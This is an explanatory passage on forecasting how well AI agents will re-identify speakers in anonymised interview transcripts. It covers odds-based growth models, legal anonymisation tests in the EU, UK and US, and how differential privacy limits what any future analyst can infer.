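Suppose a research institute has interviewed 400 professionals about mistakes they made at work and wants to publish the transcripts without names, employers or places. An agent with web search correctly names 108 of the speakers, or 27%, and gives wrong names for 12 others, a precision of 90%. The institute also searched for every speaker itself and found that 280 of them, or 70%, have a public trace that fits what they said, such as a conference talk or a staff profile. The other 120 have no such trace, so later agents can name at most 70% of the speakers unless more about them becomes public.

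Even the starting rate is uncertain. Lermen and colleagues also reached 27% on the Anthropic interviews, but with nine names out of 33, which is compatible with a true rate from 15% to 44%. With 400 transcripts, the range narrows to 23% to 32%.

### Running successive models on the same records

The most direct way to measure growth is a backtest, in which the institute gives older models the same transcripts. Suppose the best public model of December 2024 names 36 speakers (9%), the best of December 2025 names 68 (17%), and the current one names 108. The institute should give every model the same instructions and search tools, and compare them at the same precision. It should also use the best model from each date. Models' scores in the test on unsigned conference reviews ranged from 5% to 56%, so comparing a weak old model with a strong new one would greatly exaggerate progress.

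Backtests can also understate growth. An old model searching today's web finds pages that nobody had posted in 2024, so it scores better than it would have at the time. Newer models may refuse more often, which would lower their scores. Companies withdraw old models, so the institute should save its results each year and include some open models, whose files it can keep.

Attack methods improve along with models. Lermen and colleagues judged that their agent found three more matches in the Anthropic interviews than Li's earlier attack, an increase of 50%. But the two attacks used different selections of transcripts and different instructions, so the increase is weak evidence of how fast models are improving.

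A backtest stops being informative when it becomes too easy. In the rerun of the Netflix attack, the best agent clearly beat the classical method with two ratings per subscriber, but with eight there was almost no difference. The institute can make its test harder by giving the models only one page of each transcript. Errors in the answer key also hide progress, because if 2% of the institute's answers are wrong, even a perfect model will score only 98%.

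### Why a straight line misleads

In the invented backtest, the naming rate rose by 8 percentage points in the first year and 10 in the second. If it kept rising by 10 points a year, it would reach 77% in five years, above the ceiling, and 107% in eight. A straight line also doesn't account for the fact that agents tend to name the easiest speakers first.

It is better to project the odds, meaning the number of speakers the agent names divided by the number it could still name:

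> odds = p / (c − p)

Here p is the naming rate and c is the ceiling. The odds were 0.15 in December 2024 and 0.32 a year later, and are now 27/43, or 0.63, so they have roughly doubled each year. If they keep multiplying by a factor m every year, the naming rate after t years is

> p(t) = c / [1 + ((c − p) / p) × m^(−t)]

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, then rises in a straight line, while the naming rate follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at half the ceiling and flattens near the ceiling.

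Log-odds also measure progress better near the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, an improvement from 97% to 99% triples the odds, because the share of people who escape falls from 3% to 1%. An improvement from 50% to 52% raises the odds by only 8%.

The value of m may not stay constant. Geneticists could forecast the accuracy of predictions from DNA with a formula based on the number of people studied, but nobody has a comparable formula for naming speakers. The estimate of m also depends on small counts, 36 names in 2024 and 108 in 2026, so chance alone could account for any value from about 1.7 to 2.6.

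### Giving the records to a stronger reader

A releaser can learn how much a test missed by giving the same records to a better model. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) did this with 300 simulated users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from a respondent to a US census survey. Each user had 80 sessions with an AI assistant. The model behind the assistant summarised every session, then read all the summaries and tried to infer the attributes. The researchers later gave the same summaries to two models from other developers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

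When the assistants could consult their memory of earlier sessions, their own models inferred 59.3% of the attributes on average. Gemini inferred 66.3% from the same records and Kimi 64.8%. The gain was larger where the assistant's own model had scored lower. Gemini raised the score from 56% to 64% on one OpenAI model's records and from 65% to 70% on another's.

The study can't show how much of this gain came from a stronger model, because the assistants' models ran with reasoning off while Gemini and Kimi had it on. Kaneko and colleagues note that they did not separate the two effects. An attacker can already buy more reasoning time, so a forecaster needs to count any gain from reasoning in today's naming rate and treat only the gain from a better model as evidence about later years. The institute could measure both by running each model with reasoning on and off, where the model allows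 it.

It is also hard to say how much progress seven percentage points represents. Gemini multiplied the odds by only 1.35 if every attribute could be inferred from the records, but more than tripled them if only 70% could be. The study doesn't provide a growth rate either, because its models were all available at the same time.

### Following the cost per person

A forecaster can also plot the cost of investigating one person and extend the trend, but this can easily go wrong. In May 2026, *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported profiles that were over 90% accurate, each built from little more than a person's name and affiliation in ten minutes and for less than $3. In December, Paleka and colleagues spent about $100 per dossier. A line through these two figures would show the cost rising more than thirtyfold in seven months.

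Paleka's team produced dossiers that averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs, according to 爱范儿, while the institute's team produced names from transcripts. A cost trend is meaningful only for a fixed result, such as one correct name from the institute's transcripts at 90% precision. The institute's test cost $4 per transcript and $1,600 in total, or about $15 per correct name.

Some costs may not fall. Suppose $3 of the $4 pays for computing, which halves in price every year, and $1 pays for database access, which stays at the same price. An attempt would then cost $1.09 in 2031, compared with 13 cents if the whole $4 halved every year.

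This hardly matters for the institute, since a newspaper or a wronged client could already afford $1,600. It matters more for a company considering releasing four million chat histories, because the cost of searching all of them would fall from $16 million to about $4.4 million. Cheaper searches can't raise the naming rate above the ceiling.

### What general trends in AI can add

A backtest of two or three years is short, so forecasters also look at broader measures of AI progress. The best known is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best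 public models have reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

The horizon has been growing faster over time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Projecting from there to November 2026 would have given seven or eight hours with a 210-day doubling time and 23 hours with a 135-day doubling time.

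The growth rate is still more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

METR's 27 hours and the 30 hours that volunteers thought a person would need to write their dossiers measure different things. METR's figure is the task length at which a model fails half the time, while the volunteers were guessing how long it would take to produce a finished document with some mistakes in it. The closeness of the two figures therefore doesn't show that models have only just become good enough.

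An early mistake in a long programming task can ruin everything that follows, whereas a failed search when compiling a dossier loses only one fact. A dossier may consist of 300 separate searches that would each take a person six minutes, and a model with a six-minute horizon could complete about half of them.

Forecasters also can't apply METR's growth rate to dossiers or names. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow a hundredfold in two years, from 27 hours to about 2,700. The number of speakers an agent can name can't even triple, because it is already 108 out of 280. Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. Even within software, some tenfold increases are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results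 for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to calculate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Progress may be slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress clearly accelerated, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but it warns that the acceleration may not extend to such tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone with the list of names can easily check whether a model has named a speaker correctly, so developers could train models to do this much as they train them to write code. It is much harder to check whether a speaker secretly regrets a career, so models may improve more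 slowly at guessing this.

### The 400 interviews in 2028 and 2031

The institute can use the METR trend to set the range of growth rates it considers. Its middle case is that the odds double each year, as its backtest suggests. METR's doubling time has fallen from 210 days to about 110, so progress on its tasks is now nearly twice as fast. If naming sped up by the same factor, the odds would double twice a year, quadrupling each year. For the slow case, the institute assumes about a third of the middle pace in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.25 each year.

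The institute is also unsure of the ceiling. Some of the 280 public traces may be too vague to identify anyone, and the institute's staff may have overlooked others. The table shows the share of speakers an agent could name with a ceiling of 50%, 70% or 90%.

| Yearly growth in odds | 2028, ceiling 50% | 2028, ceiling 70% | 2028, ceiling 90% | 2031, ceiling 50% | 2031, ceiling 70% | 2031, ceiling 90% |
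|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (× 1.25) | 32% | 35% | 36% | 39% | 46% | 51% |
| Middle (× 2) | 41% | 50% | 57% | 49% | 67% | 84% |
| Fast (× 4) | 47% | 64% | 79% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

With a ceiling of 70%, the middle case gives 50% in December 2028, or 200 speakers, and 67% in December 2031, or 267.

The growth rate matters most in the two-year forecast. Moving from slow to fast growth raises the 2028 forecast by 29 points, while moving from the lowest ceiling to the highest raises it by 16. Over five years the ceiling matters more, changing the 2031 forecast by 35 points, compared with 24 for the growth rate. An institute worried about the next two years should therefore work on a better backtest, and one worried about 2031 should search more thoroughly for public traces of its speakers.

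(The backtest would give slightly different growth rates under the other ceilings, about 2.3 for 50% and 2.0 for 90%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

### Turning the naming rate into a date

Under Mosca's inequality as adapted to published data, a release fails if x, the protection period, is longer than z, the time until an unacceptable inference becomes feasible. To find z, the institute has to decide what naming rate it would consider unacceptable. If it promised every speaker anonymity, it needs no forecast, because an agent can already name 108 of them. Suppose instead that it told the speakers that some of them might be recognised, but that most would stay unnamed for five years. The unacceptable rate, q, is then 50%, and

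> z = ln[q(c − p) / (p(c − q))] / ln(m)

With a ceiling of 70%, z is 6.2 years for slow growth, 2.0 for middle growth and 1.0 for fast growth. The promise would hold only in the slow case. If the institute gives the slow and fast cases a 25% chance each and the middle case 50%, it has a 75% chance of breaking its promise.

A different ceiling could reverse this conclusion. If the ceiling is 50%, the rate approaches 50% but never reaches it, so the institute would keep its promise at any growth rate. If the ceiling is 90%, z is 4.8 years even with slow growth, and the institute would break its promise in all three cases.

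### Asking forecasters and scoring them

The weights of 25%, 50% and 25% are one institute's judgement. The institute could ask several people who know about attacks, language models or the speakers' professions to write down their own forecasts, then exchange reasons and revise their numbers. It would take the median of the revised forecasts. The panel should estimate the growth rate and the ceiling separately, as well as the final date, because a single assumption can determine the answer. METR notes that changing one parameter in a prominent model of AI timelines moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

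Forecasters who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The remedy is to score their forecasts later, which requires questions that will still have clear answers then.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below roughly 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. By March, she thought this forecast was much too conservative because METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge that model, so the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

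METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. By then METR had added much longer tasks, so it is unclear whether 27 hours on the new set is more or less than 24 on the old one. No one seems to have scored a comparable set of forecasts about re-identification.

The institute can avoid this problem by keeping the transcripts, the answer key and the instructions unchanged. It could ask its panel whether the best public model will name at least 35% of the speakers in December 2027. The forecast for that date is 31% in the slow case, 39% in the middle case and 50% in the fast case. If the institute waits until then to publish, it can repeat the test on all 400 transcripts, with a margin of error of about five points. If it publishes first, later models may train on the transcripts and on any articles that name the speakers, so it should hold some transcripts back for testing.

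The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the model reaches 35% and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.27 by exaggerating to 95%. Since a single result could be luck, the institute should ask many short-term questions, such as how each profession's naming rate will change in six months.

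### Surprises and when to stop estimating

A smooth curve leaves out sudden changes, and some of these raise the ceiling. If ten more speakers a year publish something that matches their interviews, the ceiling will be 82.5% in 2031, and the middle forecast will rise from 67% to 79%. The institute can partly foresee this by asking speakers what they expect to publish.

A newly discovered signal is harder to foresee. Suppose someone finds that transcripts preserve enough of a person's habits of speech to match them to recorded talks, and 60 of the 120 speakers without a written trace have appeared in such recordings. The ceiling would rise to 85%, which the backtest would not have predicted, just as tests of older X-ray models gave little sign that the images revealed race.

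A leak of the table that links transcript numbers to names would be the worst surprise. Anyone who obtained it could name all 400 speakers without AI. If the chance of a leak is 1% a year, it is about 5% over five years and 40% over fifty. The institute could remove this risk by destroying every copy of the table before publication, but it would then need another way to score its forecasts.

The institute can add such events to its forecast by giving each one a yearly probability and recalculating the naming rate with the new ceiling. It will have little evidence for most of these probabilities, but using them is still better than leaving the events out, which amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

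If the protection period is long enough, the growth rate is not worth estimating. With a ceiling of 70%, it would take an agent about 2.5 years in the fast case, 5 years in the middle case and 15 in the slow case to name 95% of the speakers who can be named. If being named could harm speakers for more than 15 years, the institute should assume that someone will eventually name all 280 who have a public trace.

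The other 120 speakers are safe only while nothing online can be matched to them. Over several decades, the institute would have to predict what each of them, their employers and their relatives will put online, so it would be safer to assume a ceiling of 100%. It should make the same assumption for a shorter period if harm to even one speaker would be unacceptable, or if it can't test the strongest available models.

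## Applying legal tests that look ahead

The research institute estimates that an agent can name 108 of its 400 speakers today and might name 200 by the end of 2028. Any legal duty to act on that forecast depends on the country. Most privacy laws cover only data about identifiable people, so an organisation that can show nobody is identifiable may publish almost freely. The laws differ on whose ability to identify people the organisation must consider, and on whether it must allow for future tools.

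### Europe's duty to consider later technology

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data about a person is personal if that person is identifiable. Recital 26, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the law, sets out the test for identifiability. The test covers all the means that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time required, the technology available when the data is processed and "technological developments". The recital doesn't specify how many years ahead to consider.

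In 2007, under an older directive, a working party of national regulators suggested a way to set the time horizon. In its view, a data holder should consider how technology might develop during the period in which it will process the data. A holder that plans to delete the data after a month can ignore later tools. If it plans to keep the data for ten years, it should also consider whether people could be identified in the ninth year, which could make the data personal at that point. The horizon is therefore how long the holder plans to keep the data, which may be much shorter than the protection period.

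This advice suits a hospital that keeps a file on its own server and can delete or restrict it in year nine, but not published data, because others can keep copies indefinitely.

The Article 29 Working Party took a stricter line in its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). It wanted anonymisation to be as permanent as erasure, and told data holders to reassess the risk of re-identification regularly because it could grow. It also considered individual travel records, even without names, to be personal data for anyone who held them, as long as anybody kept the originals. By that reasoning, the leisure centre could not treat its published visit records as anonymous unless it deleted its own log. *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014* (El Emam and Álvarez, 2015) questioned whether organisations could put the recommendations into practice.

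The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* on 7 July 2026. The draft would have data holders consider "reasonably foreseeable technological developments" and leave a safety margin for analysts' growing abilities. The board expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and quicker. It cautions against assuming that nobody will want to try, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident.

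The risk of identification must be insignificant for every person in the file, though it doesn't have to be zero. If one speaker is identifiable, the institute must treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles that speaker's record separately. The 400 interviews therefore fail the test today, even without a forecast of what future AI could infer.

A file that passes the test today is harder to judge. The EDPB says that if the risk of identification later becomes more than insignificant, the data becomes personal again, and whoever controls it is accountable for what they do with it. The EDPB also describes periodic reassessment as good practice, though a publisher's reassessment could only affect files it releases later.

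Public consultation on the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation closed on 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The final version will replace the 2014 opinion (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). As of December 2026, the guidelines are still a draft.

### Whose abilities count

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged the rescue of Spain's Banco Popular. It later invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, with a random code in place of each writer's name. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. Some of the writers complained that the SRB had never told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

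In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that cannot undo the coding or identify people by checking other sources. The Court rejected the argument of the Supervisor, who oversees EU bodies, that coded comments were personal data for everyone because the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had the key. But the SRB still had a duty to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, which were personal data for the SRB.

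The Court also repeated that a means of identification doesn't count if the risk is insignificant in practice, for example because the law prohibits it or it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. The legal status of a file therefore depends partly on prices. Spending $2,200 on an investigator to name one ordinary swimmer might be disproportionate, but it is hard to call a $4 search by an AI agent disproportionate.

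The ruling is of little help to someone publishing data openly. If a holder gives data to recipients who have reasonable means of identifying the people it describes, the data is personal for those recipients and indirectly for the holder. Anyone can download a public file, so the leisure centre must consider whether insurers, neighbours or journalists could identify people in it, even if its own staff could not.

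### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that information would not be personal for every organisation just because one of them could identify the person. Each organisation would consider the means it was itself reasonably likely to use to identify the person.

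Another proposed sentence went further than the Court. According to IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus*, a Commission representative confirmed that the sentence was meant to overrule the principle that a recipient's ability to identify people can make data personal for the organisation that supplied it. A holder that had destroyed its key and couldn't identify anyone would then have much less legal reason to forecast what recipients might do. A recipient who could identify people would still have to follow the GDPR.

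The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed with the critics. The position they announced on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called this a step in entirely the wrong direction (*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*).

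When the Council announced its position, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, and the institutions cannot negotiate a final text until it does. MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned. The old definition, as the Court interpreted it in the SRB case, therefore still applies in December 2026 and is the one to use when planning a release.

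### An intruder, an expert and a ban

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition when it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends checking data with the motivated intruder test. The intruder starts with no knowledge of the people in the data but wants to identify one of them. They are reasonably competent, search the web and public records, and may question people who know something. In the basic version, they have no hacking skills or specialist equipment and don't commit crimes such as burglary.

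A data holder can hire someone to play the motivated intruder. The test keeps up with technology because a reasonably competent person in 2026 can use an AI agent that nobody had when the regulator introduced the test in 2012. But it measures only what that person can do now, so the regulator advises repeating it. The test also leaves out people with prior knowledge, such as the woman in the next lane, who already knows when the swimmer was away. The holder has to consider them separately.

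US health privacy rules allow expert determination as an alternative to removing the 18 kinds of detail on the Safe Harbor list. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. The expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with the data and other reasonably available information. The rules set no numerical limit for the risk and no expiry date for the determination.

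Guidance from the US health department in 2012 describes experts who issue time-limited findings. They estimate how computing power and access to other data will change, then state how long their conclusion should hold. When that period ends, an expert should re-examine the data before the holder releases more of it. The end of the period doesn't mean that data already released has become unsafe.

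The formula used for the interviews can help set such a date. Suppose an agent can name 0.2% of the patients in a hospital file, the ceiling is 70%, and the expert considers anything up to 1% very small. If the odds double each year, the rate will reach 1% in 2.3 years. With fast growth (× 4 a year) it will take 14 months, and with slow growth (× 1.25 a year) more than seven years. A cautious expert would therefore limit the finding to about a year. Adding a date also makes the finding a forecast that others can check.

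The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule, which took effect in April 2025, doesn't depend on such estimates. It prohibits or restricts many transactions that would give China, Russia and four other countries, or people and companies linked to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. It applies even if the data is anonymised or encrypted. The thresholds include genomic data on more than 100 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices and health data on more than 10,000 people. The government reasons that these countries can use AI, along with other large datasets, to re-identify people.

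The rule counts logs of exercise habits as health data. An American leisure centre with 10,001 members therefore could not sell its swimming file to a Chinese company, regardless of what an expert concluded about the risk. But the rule is aimed at commercial dealings and excludes data already available in open repositories, so it seems to leave free publication largely unrestricted. The centre might still be able to post the same file online.

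| Test | Whose abilities count | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the 2026 draft guidelines | Anyone reasonably likely to get the data | Reasonably foreseeable technology, no fixed period |
| British motivated intruder | A competent outsider with no prior knowledge | The present, with repeat tests |
| US expert determination | An anticipated recipient | Until an expiry date, if the expert sets one |
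| US bulk-data rule | Foreign governments, by assumption | No estimate needed |

### When an inference is itself protected

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, political opinions and sexual orientation. In August 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in OT (C-184/20) that this protection also covers information capable of revealing a sensitive fact through comparison or deduction. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The declarations didn't mention sexual orientation, but readers could often infer it from the partner's name.

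A 2024 ruling, Lindenapotheke, applied similar reasoning to online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies. It treated the orders as health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. On this reasoning, the leisure centre's detailed file may contain health data about member 4471, since it suggests she had an operation.

Neither ruling sets how probable the inference must be or settles whether data is sensitive if only a future model could make the inference. Anyone could draw the conclusion about the Lithuanian officials, but radiologists in 2018 could not have seen a patient's race in a chest X-ray. If the possibility of a later discovery were enough, almost any detailed record of a person would count as sensitive.

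The EDPB's draft addresses the separate question of whether an inference stops a file from being anonymous. Like Francis and Wagner, the board excludes general lessons that also apply to people outside the file. Under the draft, an inference counts against anonymity if it concerns an identifiable person, depends on their own record and could affect their interests. The holder can check the second condition by removing the person's record and seeing whether the inference still works.

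California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a business draws them from certain kinds of data to build a profile of a consumer. In March 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that this includes inferences a business makes internally, even from public records. If a data broker inferred in 2031 that a Californian swimmer had once had a hip replaced, and added this to her profile, she could ask to see it, provided she knew the broker existed.

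This right applies only after someone has made the inference, while the OT ruling protects the original data beforehand. California does look ahead when it defines de-identified data as data that nobody could reasonably use to infer information about a particular consumer. The business must also promise not to re-identify anyone and bind recipients by contract to the same rules, which is difficult if it posts the file for anyone to download.

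### One file with two answers

Suppose the leisure centre wants to publish a month of pulse recordings from 300 swimmers, without names, ages or dates. It hires a tester to act as the motivated intruder. She searches the web, asks around at the pool and tries a commercial AI agent. She can't identify any of the swimmers, because none of them has put pulse recordings online, so the file passes the test.

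Under the EDPB's draft, the centre would also consider a company that sold fitness watches to 40 of the swimmers and holds their earlier recordings with their names. Each person's recording is unique. The file would be personal data if the company could reliably and cheaply match even one swimmer to an earlier recording.

The centre might reply that data-protection law would forbid the company from doing this. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but not if there is evidence that a ban is poorly enforced or that others have broken it in similar situations. It gives contracts less weight than laws. (A specific ban on re-identification, such as Australia proposed in 2016, would strengthen the centre's argument, at least for companies within reach of its courts.)

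The two tests give different results because the intruder in the British test has only what an outsider can find, while the watch company already has the matching recordings. Since British law also uses the GDPR's definition, a careful British releaser would not rely on the intruder test alone. The difference could also disappear if the company's database leaked in 2030, because an ordinary intruder could then identify the swimmers too.

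### How far ahead the law should look

The best argument for assuming the strongest future analyst is that no one can withdraw the data after publication, even if its legal status changes. A European regulator could declare the pulse file personal data in 2035, when thousands of people might already have copies. The swimmers would bear the harm, although the centre chose to publish the file and had the best chance to examine it beforehand.

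The assumption would also be clearer than a duty to consider "reasonably foreseeable" technology, because the centre would only have to estimate the ceiling, not predict the models of 2035. But someone would still have to decide what auxiliary data to assume. If that data were unlimited, the rule would be clear mainly because it would prohibit nearly everything.

Treating health records as personal data even after identifying details are removed would hinder research. Scientists can still use personal data under the GDPR, but they need a legal basis, and openly publishing health records would often require each patient's explicit consent. Patients whom a hospital can't trace would be left out of the data, which could make the results less representative. Data holders might also put less effort into removing identifying details if doing so didn't change the data's legal status.

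A duty to look only a limited way ahead is fairer to researchers but vaguer. In the hospital example, three defensible growth rates gave expiry dates ranging from 14 months to more than seven years away. A regulator investigating a failure would know which rate had turned out to be right, and could easily blame the hospital for something that few people had foreseen.

As a compromise based on the working party's ten-year example, the law could require a publisher to state a protection period and record why it expects identification to remain unlikely throughout, including the growth rate and auxiliary data it assumes. A regulator would judge the publisher on the evidence available at release. This would be manageable for a location trace, but a publisher of genomes would have to assume the strongest analyst or keep the data under controlled access.

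Publishers would be tempted to choose short periods. Regulators could prevent this by setting minimums for each type of data, much as governments fix how long census returns stay closed. None of the laws described here requires such a statement yet, but a publisher can write one voluntarily, and it would be useful evidence if someone later challenged the decision to release the data.

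## Releasing statistics with a guarantee against any future analyst

To justify a protection period, a publisher has to assume a growth rate and a list of auxiliary data, and either could be wrong. Differential privacy is the one widely used method that needs neither assumption. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published output, and the limit holds no matter who analyzes that output later. Wood, Altman and colleagues (2018) write in *Differential privacy* that the method also protects against attacks that are "currently unforeseen". In exchange, the publisher has to release statistics containing random errors instead of the records.

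### The definition

The method goes back to a 2006 conference paper, which its authors later expanded as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017). A procedure M is differentially private if

> Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs. M is the whole process that turns the data into a publication, including its random choices, and Pr is the probability over those choices. The number e is about 2.718. The releaser chooses ε (epsilon), the privacy parameter.

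If ε is 0, the output cannot depend on anyone's data and is useless. If ε is 1, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with member 4471's true record as with any other record in its place. Many systems also add a tiny number δ (delta) to the right-hand side, which allows rare outputs to exceed the limit.

### Randomised response by hand

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for asking people embarrassing questions. Suppose the leisure centre asks all 10,000 members whether they have had a joint replaced. Each member secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

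A member who had the operation says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4, and a member who didn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from a member who had the operation, and a "no" is three times as likely from one who didn't. This makes ε the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

The centre can still estimate the total. If a share p of members had the operation, the expected share of "yes" answers is

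> 1/4 + p/2

If 2,750 members say "yes", p is 5%, or 500 members. The coins make this estimate uncertain by about 170 members either way.

Members who answer like this don't have to trust the centre. If they do trust it, the centre can collect true answers and add noise only to the total, the arrangement Dwork, McSherry and colleagues studied. One member can change the total by at most one, so the centre needs only a little noise. It can add a random whole number drawn so that each step away from zero is a third as likely as the one before. With the same ε of 1.1, the published total is exactly right half the time and within three of the truth 98% of the time. An error of three hardly matters in a total of 500, but it would make a count of two useless, such as the number of swimmers over 90 in a small village.

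### Why a better model cannot weaken it

Suppose someone gives the published total to a model built in 2045. The model reaches a particular conclusion only for certain totals. Those totals form one of the sets S in the definition, so the same limit applies to the conclusion. If the model makes random choices, the argument holds for each way they could turn out, and therefore on average. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how long it runs.

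Auxiliary data can change what an analyst believes before reading the release. By Bayes' rule,

> odds afterwards = odds before × Pr[output if the fact is true] / Pr[output if it is false]

and differential privacy caps the last ratio at e^ε, provided that the fact affects only that person's record. An analyst who thinks there is a 1% chance that the swimmer had an operation starts with odds of 1 to 99. With an ε of 1, the odds can rise to 2.7 to 99, a belief of about 2.7%. With an ε of 8, they can rise 2,981-fold to about 30 to 1, or 97%.

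| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 1% belief can rise to | A 50% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | × 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | × 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and most outputs would shift an analyst's beliefs much less. But the limits depend on ε, so a releaser who announces "differential privacy" without giving ε has promised almost nothing.

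### How the loss adds up

Each release about the same person can multiply the odds again, so the values of ε add up. If the centre publishes a new total every year with an ε of 1, the limit after eight years is 8. In the same way, a member who answered the coin question every week with fresh tosses would gradually reveal the truth, because about three-quarters of her answers would match it. (With a small δ, a tighter calculation gives a total that grows more slowly over many releases.)

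Apple's early use of differential privacy shows that a system can carry that name and still allow a large total privacy loss. Narayanan and Shmatikov cite a 2017 analysis that found an ε of 16 per day in Apple's system. They put the resulting risk at over a million times what scholars recommended, since e^16 is about 3.3 million times e^1, and called it "differential privacy theater". Apple disputed the analysis, partly because it added up losses from different kinds of data. The figure describes software from nearly a decade ago, but it is still a reason for releasers to state the total ε per person over the whole life of a series.

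Publishing many accurate statistics unavoidably causes some loss of privacy. Boston University's *Lecture 2* outlines an attack devised by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim. Suppose the centre answers every possible question of the form "how many of these members had the operation?" with an error of at most E. An analyst with unlimited computing power tries every possible list of patients and discards any list whose counts differ from the centre's answers by more than E.

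Any list that survives is wrong about at most 4E members. The list implies a count of zero for the group of patients it leaves out, while the true count is the size of that group. Both counts are within E of the published answer, so the group has at most 2E people. The same argument limits the number of people whom the list wrongly includes to 2E. With errors of up to 100, the analyst would be right about at least 9,600 of the 10,000 members.

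### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy still lets people learn facts about the world. CSE 163's *Differential Privacy*, a set of course notes, uses an example from the book *The Ethical Algorithm* in which Roger is a London doctor who smokes in 1950. The British Doctors Study shows that smoking causes lung cancer. Anyone who knows that Roger smokes can then infer that he is at higher risk, and an insurer could charge him more. This would happen whether or not he had taken part in the study, so differential privacy permits it.

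In the same way, a future model could learn from accurate statistics that gaps in swimming are associated with joint replacements. It could then infer the swimmer's operation from a neighbour's post about her absence, however small ε is. Templ and colleagues therefore recommend testing for attribute inference even when a release has a formal guarantee. A releaser who considers the general pattern harmful has to withhold it.

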